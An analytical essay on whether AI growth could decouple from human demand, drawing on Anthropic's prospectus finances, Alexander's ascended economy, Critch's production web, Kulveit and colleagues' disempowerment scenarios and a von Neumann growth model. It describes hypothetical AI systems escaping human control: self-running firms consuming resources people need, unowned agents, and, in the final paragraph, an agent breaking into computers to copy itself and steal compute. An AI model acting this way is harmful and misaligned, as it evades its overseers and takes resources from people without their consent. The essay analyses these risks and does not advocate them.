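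In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described "reverse adaptation", which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." Winner thought that large technological organisations do this by controlling their markets, influencing the politicians who regulate them, promoting the needs they serve, looking for a mission that suits their existing equipment, and finding or inventing a crisis that justifies expansion.

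Anthropic's finances give it a reason to behave like this. By November 2026 it had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September. Sacra puts its contracted future revenue at only $13.8 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's share prospectus, which says Anthropic must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

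Anthropic has already agreed to pay for so much computing power that it will look hard for uses for it. But it can't simply create the demand it needs, because most of its customers can cut their spending or leave at short notice. If customers don't come, its investors could lose a great deal of money.

### The ascended economy and the production web

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagined how companies might lose all connection to people. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. To raise profits, the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots. Then an automated investment fund buys it, and it switches to making batteries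 for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could grow enormously without benefiting anyone.

Alexander also gave a version with only two companies. One makes mining robots and accepts payment in steel, and the other makes steel and accepts payment in mining robots. They could trade and expand forever without anyone else wanting either product.

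Alexander was not convinced that demand for AI could grow without human demand behind it. He argued that the first companies had to sell to people, that the next ones sold to companies that sold to people, and that nobody has a reason to pay for a loop of companies that serves no one. People would also remain the "stockholders of last resort", since someone had to put up the original money. He allowed that it could still happen by accident, or through a long chain of companies in which each serves the next slightly imperfectly. If each of 100 companies kept 99% of its effort on what the next one needed, only 37% of the effort would still be on target at the end.

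Alexander's example of an accidental loop is two pricing programs that raised the price of a book about flies to $23 million. This is a weak example of demand because nobody paid that price, and changing a number on a website cost almost nothing. Two companies digging up ore and building robots would have to keep covering their costs.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition might produce such an economy without an accident. In its scenario, companies adopt software that automates management because companies without it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading with each other and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it. For years people enjoy plenty of cheap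 goods, while company boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people object, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and the companies slowly use up the farmland, water and air that people need.

Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers, and in another, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives them all. Critch therefore thinks that making each AI system follow its owner's wishes may not be enough, and that companies and governments would also have to reduce that pressure.

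The story explains why companies might stop needing human workers better than it explains why they would stop serving their owners. A company that follows its shareholders' wishes can automate everything, reinvest most of its profits and still pay them a dividend.

Kulveit and colleagues reason from wages. In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour equals about 60%. People can buy coffee because employers need their work and pay them for it. If AI did the work, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

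Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay well off through investments or government payments, but almost all economic activity might go into AI operations such as building computing infrastructure. In their harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

Lower wages alone wouldn't remove human demand. Suppose labour's share fell from 60% of national income to 10%. The other 50 points would go to whoever owned the AI, with some going to governments through taxes. Factories might make more yachts and less coffee, but people would still choose what to buy. For their demand to disappear, the owners would also have to lose control of how their money is spent. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen, because managers will hand decisions about investment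 and suppliers to AI, and some AI systems may in effect own themselves. This loss of control is the least certain part of the argument, and without it the result would be extreme inequality rather than an economy without human demand.

### Growth without consumers

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1937 that an economy can keep growing even if nobody consumes what it makes. In his model, each production process uses fixed amounts of some goods and yields fixed amounts of others. Workers appear only through the food and other necessities they use up, which count as inputs just as coal does. Everything beyond those necessities goes back into production.

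Let aᵢⱼ be the amount of good i that process j uses, bᵢⱼ the amount it yields, and xⱼ the scale at which it runs. The economy can grow steadily by a factor α per period if, for every good i,

Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ α · Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

This period's output of each good must cover next period's larger needs. Von Neumann proved that, under a few conditions, α has a maximum, and that in equilibrium the interest rate equals the growth rate.

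Suppose that, in Alexander's example of two companies, a robot produces 12.1 tonnes of steel in a year and then wears out, and an automated factory turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new robot. An economy with R robots and S tonnes of steel will have S/10 robots and 12.1R tonnes a year later. Over two years, both amounts grow by a factor of 12.1/10, or 1.21, so the steady growth rate is 10% a year. For example, an economy that starts with 100 robots and 1,100 tonnes of steel has 110 robots and 1,210 tonnes the next year.

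If people take 1.1 of every 12.1 tonnes of steel for cars and saucepans, growth falls to about 4.9% a year. If they take 2.1 tonnes, growth stops. This economy grows fastest with no consumers. Derived demand usually leads back to a consumer, but here the demand for steel and the demand for robots derive from each other.

The model leaves out who owns the robots and why the owners reinvest everything. An owner might be saving up for 30 years, by which time the 100 robots would have become about 1,745, and then switch the whole economy to making saucepans. A government might be building up heavy industry for a war. Or the companies might run themselves, with nobody able to stop them. The equations are the same in all three cases, although people are in charge in the first two. Von Neumann also assumed unlimited raw materials, whereas a real economy of this kind would eventually run short of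 ore.

To estimate roughly how strongly competition would favour companies that ignore people, suppose one group of companies in the example gives people 1% of its steel each year and a rival group gives them nothing. The first group grows by 9.4% a year instead of 10%. After 30 years the rival group is only 16% larger, but after 300 years it is about 4.5 times as large. If serving people slows growth so little, competition alone would take a very long time to push people out. Asking people for decisions could be a much bigger disadvantage, because a company that waits a week for its board to approve a deal may lose the deal to a company that doesn't wait.

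### Does somebody always pay?

The obvious objection to all these scenarios is that AI needs chips and electricity, and somebody has to pay for them. Most replies to this objection still rely on human demand, but of a different kind.

Owners may want growth or power rather than anything they could consume. A billionaire might put every dollar of profit into more data centres for decades, out of ambition. The growth of AI would then have little to do with consumers, but it would still depend on what a person wanted.

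Two governments may each buy AI for security only because the other has it, and both might prefer a world in which neither had it, like the bank and the thieves after both adopt cheaper technology. Each government still orders its own systems and could stop, though it would then fall behind. People can therefore keep a race going even when none of them wants its outcome.

Agents may also hold budgets. If an owner gives an agent $1,000 to spend on research, the agent chooses what to buy, but the owner chose the purpose, and the work ends when the money runs out. An agent that earned more than it spent could keep working. AI systems generally can't legally own property, but an agent can control a digital wallet or run a company on its owners' behalf.

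Alexander's example is a ride-hailing program that matches drivers with passengers, takes payment in Bitcoin and offers part of its income to anyone who supplies the computing power it needs. It would have no owner and no staff, and a government would find it very hard to shut down. But it would survive only as long as people wanted rides. Ownership and custom are separate matters:

| | People buy the results | Only AI systems buy the results |
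|---|---|---|
| People own the business | An ordinary company | Steel and robot companies with human shareholders |
| Nobody owns the business | Alexander's ride-hailing program | Steel and robot companies that run themselves |

A business has no human demand behind it only if it has neither human customers nor human owners who want it to continue.

### Who pays for AI now

Anthropic's accounts are useful here because the company disclosed them in detail before selling shares to the public. According to Kahn, businesses that pay by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of revenue over the 12 months to September, an average of about $2.2 million. The other 40 million or so customers spent an average of about $230.

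Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. Companies may have given Claude to more of their staff or handed it more tasks, or their agents may have triggered more work per task. The accounts can't separate these causes, so AI-triggered work could account for much of the growth, though customers have kept paying whatever the cause.

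Some of those customers are AI companies themselves. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of the company's revenue in 2025. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which sell AI coding tools to programmers. No customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026, although the five largest together provided about a quarter.

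Sales between AI firms can make demand look larger than it is. Suppose a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool, the tool's maker pays $60 of that to a model developer, and the developer pays $30 of that to a cloud company. Together the three firms report $190 of revenue, but the programmer paid only $100. Firms also count revenue differently. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Anthropic counts the full value of some sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI deducts the cloud company's share from certain sales, so their revenues aren't directly comparable.

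AI companies also invest in, buy from and sell to one another. Google owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, sells its models and competes with it. Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre and part of another from xAI, a rival developer, for up to $15 billion a year. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it all on that company's data centres, the cloud company gains $10 billion in sales even if nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. The cloud company can keep doing this only while its owners expect real customers later.

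Developers are also heavy users of their own computing power. Epoch AI compiled the following figures, using press reports for Anthropic and share prospectuses for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai:

| | Computing for research and development | Computing to serve users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
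| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The pattern seems to have continued at Anthropic. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while Sacra's figures imply total computing costs of about $8.9 billion. If the two use the same definitions, serving customers accounted for only 27% of computing costs.

So these companies spend most of their computing budget on developing AI rather than answering users' questions. That is probably the closest thing in the current figures to AI producing AI. But the companies expect to sell the result, as a carmaker does when it designs next year's model. They also account for only part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together had less than half of it at the end of 2025.

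Investors and lenders pay for much of the expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers plan infrastructure costing far more than their current profits. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that, as of June, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash coming in from their businesses by the end of the year.

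If those investors were wrong about future customers, contracts would still keep spending high for some time. An earlier version of Anthropic's prospectus put its commitments for the next decade at $518 billion or more, 80% of them non-cancellable. Computing power could keep growing for several years after people's demand for it had fallen. That growth would result from a costly human mistake, as when railway companies built lines that few passengers used.

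People also keep formal control of Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives a company run by Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust with human trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The people in charge can decide what Anthropic spends, even if they don't understand what its agents do.

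### Room for more agents

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives its November 2026 estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power as a whole. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open models.

These figures show only how many agents could run. If an agent costs $1 an hour, running 100 million of them around the clock would cost $876 billion a year, about 11 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. Unless people find that much work worth paying for, owners will have to leave chips idle or cut their prices.

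Lower prices would allow more agents for the same money, and some would probably do work that nobody would have paid for before. For instance, a company's software might by default have one agent check another's report for a cent. As capacity grows, the share of AI work that any person has deliberately chosen could become very small, but someone at each company could still refuse to pay the total bill.

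### What would count as demand without people

Some AI systems almost certainly already do work that nobody wants. Suppose an employee sets up an agent to write a weekly report and then leaves the company. Nobody reads the report, but the agent keeps writing it and the company keeps paying $500 a month. This will end when someone checks the bill or the payment card expires.

A company could estimate how much of its AI work is unwanted by pausing a random sample of its automated jobs for a week and counting how many of them anyone asks about. If nobody asked about 30% of the paused jobs, that would be a good estimate of the unwanted share. But this waste would come out of a human budget, so it couldn't grow for long without someone noticing.

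Stronger evidence would be a group of AI systems that covered their costs by selling to each other, with no person buying the final product and nobody entitled to the profits. The group would have to keep running after any money left by its founders ran out, because until then that money could be sustaining it. Cloud companies could look for such groups by tracing payments, since they already know which accounts pay for computing. A high volume of trade between agents wouldn't be enough, because a person might own every agent or be waiting for the result.

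AI could also continue without human demand by stealing computing power. Security companies were still detecting the WannaCry worm years after the 2017 outbreak, although nobody was paying to run it and the owners of the infected computers didn't want it there. An AI agent that could break into computers and run copies of itself would need neither customers nor investors. This would be harder for the most capable models than for a small worm, because they need expensive chips that few ordinary computers have. But stealing computing power doesn't require an economy of companies trading with each other, and the victims would pay for it without having agreed to.
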